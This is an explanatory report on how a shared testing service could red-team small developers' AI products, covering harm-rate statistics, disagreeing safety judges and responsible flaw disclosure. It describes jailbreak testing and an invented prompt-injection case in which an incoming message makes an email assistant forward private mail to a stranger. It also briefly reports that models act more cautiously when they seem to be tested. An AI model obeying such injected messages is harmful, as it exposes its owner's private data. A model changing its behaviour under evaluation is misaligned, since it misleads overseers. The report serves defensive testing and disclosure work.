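If a risky chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, the risky one will pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, without a harmful reply 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. A head teacher who thought the chatbot had a 50% chance of being risky should lower her estimate to 44% after it passes. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean replies bring the ratio down to 0.1, and her estimate should fall from 50% to 9%.

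Kaur's figures for rarer harms are in the table. In each row, the acceptable model has half the harm rate of the risky one.

| Harm rate of the risky model | Clean replies needed for a tenfold update | Chance that the risky model passes 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 95% |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 99.5% |

At the 5 cents per attempt assumed earlier for a chatbot, 46,049 attempts cost about $2,300. At $2 per attempt for an agent, they cost about $92,000, nearly as much as a whole test in the worked example. So a service could afford to provide good evidence about common faults in most products, but not about a catastrophe triggered by one prompt in 100,000.

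A test that finds no harmful replies can still miss a common fault. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below 0.57%. At a rate just under that limit, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would give more than 50 harmful replies a day.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a risky product is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires evidence that shifts those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean replies at a harm rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%. This standard might be right for a companion app that talks to people about self-harm, but it would be too strict for an interior-design app.

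A service should not require a perfect score, though. In the test with 458 prompts, about 90% of models with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5% would give at least one harmful reply and so fail. The number of harmful replies is a better guide. With 520 prompts, a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% is almost seven times as likely to give exactly one harmful reply as a risky model with a rate of 1%, which would give about five on average.

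### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but they seldom are. Test writers tend to produce families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, 520 prompts in families of 25 are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and a single family of 40 versions of the essay trick is equivalent to about eight.

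Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts and reported that its older model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of the prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, although responses are what users receive.

The test prompts must also resemble what users type. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Those messages came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks. Still, a model that passes a test on one kind of prompt may still respond harmfully to another.

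### What skilled testers change

A fixed list of prompts is a slow way to tell a risky product from an acceptable one. A skilled tester adapts, and Kaur's formula still works if we replace the harm rates with the chance that a whole testing campaign succeeds. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of risky products and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then 0.11 times as likely with a risky product as with an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). That one failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean replies from a fixed test for harms with a rate of 0.1%. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

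The evidence comes from the difference between how often a team breaks unacceptable products and how often it breaks acceptable ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unacceptable products but also 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses. If it fails to break a product, the odds that the product is unacceptable fall by only a third, since the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a testing service is reliable.

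An adaptive campaign also counts as a single trial, even if the tester sends 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. A second trial requires a different tester who starts afresh, without the first tester's notes. A service that wanted to give a client good evidence of safety would have to pay for this repetition, which the cost estimate above leaves out.

The service would also have to measure how often its own testers succeed. Kaur recommends trying the attack on a reference model that is known to have the fault, and notes that AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results. Because the service would delete its clients' test copies, it would need its own practice chatbots, some with planted faults and some without. It could give these to each new tester without saying which had faults. A single start-up would be unlikely to do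 this for one test, but a service could reuse the chatbots for years.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Every figure so far depends on a judgment about which replies are harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies from two versions of Meta's Llama. For the newer version, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to one judge, 7.7% according to another and 5.0% according to a human annotator.

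The judge with the lowest figure missed many replies that contained fake news or fake reviews, while the judge with the highest figure flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The two judges also differed on which version of Llama was easier to break, though the annotator found little difference. The annotator's labels are a useful reference point, but they came from one person and may contain errors.

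The judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 replies, but those included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful. A service could therefore run several cheap judges and have experts concentrate on the disputed replies. At two minutes per reply, the experts could read the 112 in less than four hours, compared with about 35 hours for all 1,040. They should also check a sample of the undisputed replies, since the judges may all make the same mistake.

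Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the judge. A shared service would have to write a definition for each product.

### Why attack success rates seldom compare

A service with 220 clients a year would collect hundreds of attack success rates, and journalists, investors and school districts would want to rank products by them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons are usually unsound. Their criticism does not apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour.

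Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the researchers had sampled 392 replies per request for the new method and picked the most promising one, while they sampled only one reply per request for the old method. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent requests to a Llama model 50 times each, without any attack, using a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful.

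The failure rates must also be accurate. Suppose that exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two chatbots, and that the judge correctly classifies 80% of each chatbot's replies. On the first chatbot, the judge catches 90% of the real failures but also flags 30% of the safe replies, so the reported failure rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second chatbot looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. This can happen in practice. Researchers have found that judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful.

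Finally, the test prompts may be harmless. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities.

A service should therefore compare a product mainly with its own earlier version, using the same attacks, number of tries and judge. If the essay trick worked 26 times out of 40 before the repair and twice afterwards, the improvement is clear without statistics. Small improvements are much harder to detect. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

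An education ministry choosing among five homework chatbots would need a separate test in which the service attacked all five in the same way and checked the judge's accuracy on each. The service should not base the comparison on rates from five private reports.

### Standard tests and tailored ones

A standard test can support such a comparison, and it is cheap because many clients share the cost. If 20 developers use a test for school products that costs $100,000 to build, each one's share is $5,000. But Weidinger, Raji and colleagues warn in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that fixed benchmarks often fail to measure what people think they measure, and that case-by-case testing rarely scales.

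Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems* gives an early example of the first problem. The company's models appeared to have no bias on BBQ, a standard test of social bias, until one of the test's developers asked whether they were answering the questions, which they were not. Similarly, an AI assistant for pharmacists that told every user to ask a doctor could get a perfect safety score while being useless.

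An assistant that answers medical questions properly can pass a standard test and still fail in a pharmacy. Its users may use abbreviations or ask about doses for a child's weight, and they may rely on a drug list that it reads from another program. If that list is out of date, the assistant may give a dangerous answer that no general set of medical questions would reveal, but that a pharmacist who knows the product could find in an afternoon.

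According to The Learning Agency's *How Do You Know if AI Is Any Good?*, education lacks a public, standardised collection of test data matched to real tasks and academic standards. A shared service might have to build one before it could offer a standard test for AI used in schools.

Agents are hardest to fit into a standard test. OpenAI observes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues likewise consider many existing methods unsuitable for systems that act on their own over time in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026). A list of 500 questions won't show what the email assistant does after it opens a malicious message, searches the inbox and drafts a reply.

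*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside evaluators run both a standard setup and one suited to the company's own tools, and report both results. A shared service could add a middle layer of sector tests. It would run a short common test on every product and a sector test on each school or medical product, but its testers would spend most of their time on the individual product. When a tailored attack worked on several school products, the service could add it to the school test.

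### From access to evidence

Giving testers a lot of access doesn't by itself make either kind of test convincing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that major AI companies have promised to let them in. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. A four-person start-up can easily arrange that, since the testers can talk to everyone.

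Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose the homework chatbot's maker claims that it is safe for children, but the test consisted of 500 direct requests for essays. The result supports only the claim that the chatbot usually refuses such requests. Showing that it is safe for children would also require evidence about wrong explanations, long conversations and children in distress.

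### Tests that developers learn to pass

A known test loses value as developers prepare for it. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that people who optimise for a measure neglect the goal behind it. This can happen without cheating. *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* (Manheim) explains that developers often "teach to the test" with material similar to the test questions, even when the questions themselves never enter the training data.

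A start-up could do this by accident when it repairs a fault. Suppose the service has 100 successful attacks on the homework chatbot, gives 60 to the company and keeps 40 for the retest. After the company adds a filter, only 3 of the 60 still work. If 18 of the other 40 still work, the filter mostly recognises the wording of the attacks it was built to stop. The service should report both rates, 5% and 45%, because the second is closer to what a determined pupil would achieve.

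Larger testing programmes also hold prompts back. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has reserve sets of prompts that its operators can rotate. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

A shared service would have more trouble keeping its prompts secret, because each prompt goes to the client's test copy and, if the client rents its model, to the model developer's servers as well. The service should assume that a prompt becomes known after a few uses, and should keep writing new ones.

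Outsiders can't check whether secret tests are any good. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that some "harmful" prompts were harmless, but they could do so only because the researchers had published the prompts. A service could publish its prompts when it retires them, leaving out any that would help an attacker.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, although the effects were small on average. To reduce this risk, testers of the homework chatbot should write as pupils do and use accounts that look like pupils'. Some risk will remain, because the attacks themselves may reveal the test.

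### Do findings lead to repair?

The best public evidence on repair concerns frontier developers. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classed 211 of the reports' 1,120 separate findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own published frameworks.

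Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

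The 86% of serious findings with no recorded response may include some that companies acted on. A company that repaired a fault quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the testers, would count as having no response. But a customer can't tell a quiet repair from no repair, so the result is still bad news for anyone who relies on published evaluations.

Start-ups that use a shared service may do better because they will have asked for the test, whereas many academics publish findings that no company requested. But they may do worse if the only engineer who can fix the fault is busy with the launch. Nobody has collected comparable figures for small developers, though a shared service could do so from its first year.

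The service would also need to make fixing problems a normal part of testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, who is responsible for each and by when, and then give progress updates. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company document and justify its changes before the verifier retests the system. For the homework chatbot, one private page would be enough. The founder might write that she will add a filter by Friday to stop the chatbot from producing finished essays, that a teacher will check the filter on Monday, and that she will leave a minor fault alone because fixing it would make the chatbot refuse sensible questions.

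The final report should give results from before and after the repair, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends for large AI companies. If a school sees only that the essay trick now works twice in 40 attempts, it won't know that the trick worked 26 times without the new filter, and it would have no reason to worry if the company later removed the filter to make the chatbot faster.

### Faults in a rented model

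A start-up that rents its model may be unable to fix a fault, even if it wants to, because the fault may be in the model, which the start-up can't retrain. Testers can check this by sending the same attack to the model without the start-up's instructions and filters. If the model still accepts a wrong answer to a long division when the user insists twice, the fault is in the model.

The company can still protect its users. The chatbot could send every sum to an ordinary calculator program and refuse to change the result, however often the child insists. If that doesn't work, the company could leave out long division for now or switch to another model. A new model may have different faults, so it would need its own test.

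The start-up should also tell the model's developer, which may be difficult. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how people who find a flaw in an AI model usually email a single company, post about it on social media, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to offer rewards for some kinds of flaws. A shared service with a contact at each major developer could send the report for the start-up, and a developer might take it more seriously if the same flaw had appeared in a dozen clients' products.

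*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends giving the model's developer and the start-up using the model the findings about their own systems, without revealing the other's confidential information. The developer would get the prompts and the failure rate, but not the start-up's hidden instructions. The start-up would learn how the model behaves in its product, but no trade secrets about the model.

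The developer may decide that the flaw isn't worth repairing, and a small customer can do little about that. The developer may also update the model for other reasons and undo the start-up's own repair. The service should therefore automate its old attacks and give them to the start-up, which can rerun them after every update and ask for help if the essay trick starts working again.

### Is it "security theater"?

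*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. The paper examines six exercises, mostly run by large AI companies. The organisers had different goals and no common standard for reporting. Testers with little time often returned to harms that were easy to produce and left harder ones unexplored. All six exercises found problems, but none led the company to hold back its model. The companies often said too little about their repairs for outsiders to judge whether the repairs had worked.

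The six cases date from the early years of AI red-teaming, and companies had disclosed only part of what they did. The more recent Belfer results suggest that undocumented repairs are still a problem.

But Feffer and colleagues also found that, in every case they examined, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want developers to use it alongside other tests, and they list questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. These include who will repair the faults, how to check the repairs, and what level of risk is acceptable. They also want reports to name the important risks that testers knowingly left out.

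*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay whose author works with the campaign group ControlAI, objects more fundamentally that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If outsiders must find a danger before anyone acts, a company can release its product whenever those outsiders find none. Kaur's calculation gives this objection some support, since a risky model with a harm rate of 0.01% would pass a test of 520 prompts 95% of the time.

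Manheim accepts many of the weaknesses of evaluations but, as his title suggests, thinks that giving up on them would be worse. Without a shared service, the company behind the homework chatbot would test it by typing in rude words for an afternoon. The service would find the essay trick and the long division fault, and the company could fix both before any child used the chatbot. Those fixes would be useful even if the service couldn't prove that no other faults remained.

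If the start-up put a badge on its website saying that a public body had tested its chatbot, it would mislead parents into thinking the chatbot was safe. It would be more honest to say that testers looked for two kinds of fault over six weeks, that the essay trick still works about once in 20 attempts, and that nobody tested how the chatbot responds to a child in distress.

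## How could findings be shared without helping attackers?

A private tester normally has to keep what it finds in a start-up's product secret. A shared service could check whether its other clients' products have the same fault, which is the best argument for pooling the work. Suppose its testers find a serious flaw in the email assistant and try the same attack 50 times on each of 20 other clients' agents. At the $2 per attempt assumed earlier, this costs $2,000 plus some staff time. If the attack works on five of the agents, the attempts cost $400 for each affected company, compared with about $95,000 for a full test.

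An attacker with the same information could break into six products with one message. The service therefore has to give the people who can fix a flaw plenty of notice before it tells anyone else.

### How often do flaws transfer?

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that flaws often transfer to similar systems. The research they cite dates from 2023, and developers have since changed how they train and protect their models. But the attack programs that Yuan and colleagues developed in 2026 against small open-weight models also worked on several companies' models, so transfer still happens. A program that produces attacks may, however, work on more models than any single prompt does.

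Other evidence suggests that a service shouldn't assume that attacks transfer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI ran identical tests on four frontier models in July 2026. It broke two of them for under $300 each but did not break the other two. In Singapore, Vietnamese testers had less success when they tried their best method in other languages.

It is hard to find good recent figures on how often a flaw in one product also affects another. A shared service could collect them by recording, for every flaw it finds, how many other products it tested for that flaw and how many had it. If very few flaws transferred, the main argument for the service would be its lower price.

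### One flaw from start to finish

Suppose the testers find that a certain kind of incoming message makes the email assistant forward private mail to a stranger in 31 of 50 attempts. The flaw and the timetable below are invented.

| Day | Who learns about the flaw | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant's maker | The exact message, the version tested, the success rate and a temporary fix |
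| 5 | Other clients with the same flaw | A warning and the temporary fix |
| 5 | The base model's developer | The message, the success rates and the number of products affected |
| 60 | The public | The type of flaw, the model affected and the repair |
| Later | New clients | The result of a test for the same flaw |

The assistant's maker can reduce the danger on the first day by making the assistant ask its owner before it sends anything. Meanwhile, the service can look for the same flaw by immediately trying the message on other products it is testing that week. Eight current clients have agents built on the same model, and the message works on three of those agents. The service has deleted its test copies of former clients' products, so it should use its contracts to ask clients in advance whether it may contact them for a new copy.

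The testers also try the message on the base model alone. It still works in 20 of 50 attempts, so at least part of the fault lies in the model. The model's developer now receives a report with a success rate for each of four products.

When the service finds a flaw in a rented model, it should tell the model's developer and the companies that build on the model in the same week, because those companies can limit the damage while the developer works on a repair. At a 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that people who test ordinary software have standard rules about whom to tell and when, but he found it unclear whom to tell when a flaw in an AI model also affects every company that builds on it.

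Sixty days is a compromise, because a longer wait leaves users exposed if somebody else finds the flaw, and a shorter one may end before the repair is ready. If the service learns that attackers are already using the message, it should warn the public at once, since keeping the flaw secret would then help only the attackers.

The public entry leaves out the message itself. It might read: "Some incoming messages can make assistants built on this model forward private mail. The developer repaired the fault in June. Assistants should ask their owners before sending." A skilled attacker could still use this as a hint about where to look, which is a good reason to publish after the repair.

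The service can prove what it knew, and when, without revealing the message. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how the company does this for flaws that Claude finds in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). Before Anthropic tells a program's maintainers about a flaw, it publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can recover the report from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic keeps the program's name and the type of flaw hidden until the time for repair is over.

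Anthropic then publishes the details. A shared service should usually keep the working message secret even after the repair, because the same message may still work on another company's model. It should also compute the hash from the whole report rather than the prompt alone, since an outsider could guess a short prompt and check the guess against its hash.

Finally, the message becomes a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned. Testers try it and a few variants on every later client's product that reads email. Fifty attempts cost about $100. The service should run this test itself, because the message wouldn't stay secret for long if hundreds of companies had copies.

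### When anyone can download the model

The process changes if the email assistant uses an open-weight model. The developer can't recall the faulty copies, so a service that waited for every copy to be safe would never publish its findings.

The service could notify the companies it knows of, give them 30 days to add a filter or a confirmation step, and then publish its warning. Longpre and Appel include model hubs, websites that host models for download, among those who should receive flaw reports. A hub could put the warning next to the download button, where it would reach people the service doesn't know about. The working attack message should stay private indefinitely.

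Secrecy matters less for some flaws than for others. If a prompt merely gets an open-weight model to stop refusing, hiding it achieves little, since users can remove the refusals anyway. Revealing the flaw in the email assistant is more dangerous because the victim is the assistant's owner. The attacker has no control over the owner's copy and needs the message to get in.

Public weights make checking easier. The service can test the model and its most popular adaptations without asking permission, and confirm that a repaired version resists the attack before recommending it.

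### A standard report and a place to send it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors that Longpre and Appel summarise, proposes a standard AI flaw report. Each report would give the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For harmful replies, it would also state how often they occur. The paper recommends that companies protect good-faith testers from legal action and pay rewards for safety flaws as well as security flaws. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone involved in fixing the flaw.

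Some of the same researchers have since built a tool for the first steps. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US non-profit that helps run several security databases, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models could have the same flaw, so someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms.

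FLARE-AI replaces these with one form. The user first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the user fills in between six and about 30 fields. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read. The user can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, the tool adds that model's developer to the list.

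FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so an attacker who broke in would not find a collection of unfixed flaws. But without stored reports, it can't detect when many people report the same flaw. A shared service would need to store reports and guard them well. It could keep the prompts that exploit the flaws on a separate computer with no internet connection, and let most of its staff see only descriptions of the flaws.

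Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues warn that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to it. They leave to future work the flaws that spread when one company builds on another's model, which a shared service would be best placed to trace. The service could do the checking and send out the results through FLARE-AI.

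### What CVE numbers do for software

Software companies have for decades had a common system for naming flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE oversees the organisations authorised to issue CVE numbers, each for its own range of products, and settles disputes. These organisations had published 93,450 CVEs in 2026 by November 9, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

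One of these, CVE-2026-5194, identifies a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that other programs use to encrypt connections. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A company whose product contains wolfSSL can search for the number, find out whether its version has the flaw and, if so, install the repaired one. Without a shared number, two security firms might describe the flaw differently, and the company might not know whether it had one problem or two.

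The flaw in the email assistant would be harder to number.

| Question | Typical software flaw | Flaw in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack work? | Usually the same way every time | In 31 of 50 attempts |
| Which version has it? | A numbered release | Unclear if the developer updates a hosted model without telling users |
| What is the repair? | A patch that users install | Retraining, a filter or fewer permissions, which may only make failures rarer |
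| Who else has it? | Products that contain the same code | Possibly unrelated models as well |

Longpre and colleagues add that testers may be unable to reproduce a flaw in a hosted model once its developer has changed it, so nobody can check the record later. Many of the faults a shared service would find also aren't security flaws. For example, no attacker is involved when a chatbot gives in to a child who insists on a wrong answer.

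At DEF CON in 2024, organisers tried a procedure designed for such cases. They told participants what a model was supposed to do, and participants had to show with statistics that it fell short. An independent panel settled disputes. A shared service could use this approach to number its findings, recording a failure rate and test date for each, without having to decide whether a model simply has or lacks a flaw.

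The service should still use CVE numbers where they fit. Microsoft's testers, for example, found an outdated video program inside an AI product, which is an ordinary software flaw. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, told the 2024 workshop that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. FLARE-AI can also produce reports with the fields that a CVE request needs, including for flaws such as prompt injection.

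### May small developers join the existing exchanges?

Frontier developers already exchange findings. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement covering three kinds of information. *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological weapons. The forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but gives no figures for flaws shared or repaired.

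A small developer has little chance of joining the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must prove that it can build frontier models or offer them at scale, and must help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, but will start with other frontier companies.

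The Forum's members have good reason to be cautious, because a list of working jailbreaks would be dangerous if it leaked, and every new member makes a leak more likely. But the maker of the homework chatbot doesn't need to see the list if someone who has it can try the relevant attacks on the chatbot. A public testing service might persuade the Forum to share the list with it on those terms, and could offer findings from hundreds of small products in return.

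In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations, led by NVIDIA, proposed a broader exchange called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the proposal as a draft for public comment. Muncaster (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and that the exchange could publish tests and settings for anyone to reuse. No single company would control its conclusions.

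Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable part, because companies never publish them. He said that when an agent misuses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". A shared service would find near misses in its tests every week.

SAFE could suit small developers better than the Forum does, but they might struggle to meet its deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have, for example, 72 hours to notify customers of an incident. A start-up with one engineer might still be working out what had happened by then, so the service could offer to write and send the start-up's reports.

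### Why a client might refuse to share

A founder may worry that admitting a flaw will bring lawsuits or drive away customers, especially if her competitors admit nothing. The service can ease this worry by routinely entering every client's findings, so that no company stands out for volunteering. Careful wording also helps. FLARE-AI's designers changed a field called "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after experts objected that the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing.

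The service should also leave out clients' names, but this doesn't always hide who they are. If only one company sells a homework chatbot in Welsh, an entry about "a Welsh homework chatbot" identifies it. The service can describe the flaw more generally or wait to publish until it has found the same flaw elsewhere. It should also tell founders before they sign that anonymity has a limit. If the email assistant has already sent real customers' mail to strangers, those customers need to know, and the law may require the company to tell them.

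Sharing can also expose business secrets. The start-up's hidden instructions can usually stay private, but some attacks work only with them in place. In those cases, the testers can try to reproduce the attack with invented instructions. If that fails, the service should ask the start-up for permission to send the relevant lines and explain that the flaw may not get fixed without them.

Competition law is also a worry because many clients will be rivals. Authorities generally object when competitors exchange prices or plans, or agree to hold back products. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements allow members to share findings while complying with competition law, so the problem seems manageable, although the Forum doesn't explain how. A shared service has the advantage that its clients never need to talk to each other. It should report flaws and fixes but not launch dates or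 sales figures, and each client should decide alone whether to delay a release.

### More reports than anyone can repair

Sharing findings helps only if someone fixes the flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of the ledger's entries as of November 2 by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

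| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes than in early September, although Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger. Anthropic's own dashboard is more favourable, counting 629 repaired flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two accounts and found VulnCheck's criticism only partly justified. He points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own software. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have not yet repaired most of the flaws it has reported to them.

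Checking causes part of the delay. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, partly because some maintainers had asked for everything. Those maintainers then have to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Six were minor, and nine were still awaiting a decision.

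More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates, a label Anthropic uses when two of its own findings prove to be the same bug. Garrity instead takes them as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. A shared service for AI flaws could receive even more duplicates, because an attacker can reword one prompt in many ways. Researchers warned the designers of FLARE-AI that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that groups them by meaning.

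Grouping faults that share an underlying flaw could greatly reduce the number of reports developers receive. Suppose a service runs 220 tests a year and finds ten faults in each, and 30% of the faults come from models made by five developers. Reporting each of these faults separately would send the developers 660 reports a year, an average of 132 each. If each underlying flaw appears in 11 products on average, the service can combine them into 60 reports, an average of 12 per developer, each showing how many products the flaw affects.

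The service should also rank reports by severity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares to the one used for software flaws. The proposed scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. This is a sensible start for jailbreaks, but a wrong explanation of long division would get a low score, so the service would need a second scale for harm to ordinary users.

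AI might also repair more of the flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious software flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every attack route without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but a service should retest AI-written repairs as thoroughly as any others.

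Some repairs need dedicated staff. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation and a group of large companies launched Akrites, which gives important open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process (Linux Foundation, 2026). A testing service could do something similar on a small scale by hiring two repair engineers. At $350,000 each, they would add about 3% to the $20.8 million budget in the worked example. They could build a confirmation step for email assistants once and help all four affected companies install it.

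## What could go wrong if one body did most of the testing?

A shared confirmation step could protect all four email assistants with the forwarding flaw, but any weakness in that step would affect all four. Having one body do most of the testing carries the same risk on a larger scale, and it also gives power to whoever controls the testers. No body has yet done most of the testing for small AI developers, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, a US government testing centre and other industries.

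### One blind spot in 200 products

Suppose 200 AI products go through testing and each has a 30% chance of still having a serious flaw afterward. On average, 60 products will have one, whether one team or many do the testing. But the number of teams affects how much the actual count can differ from 60.

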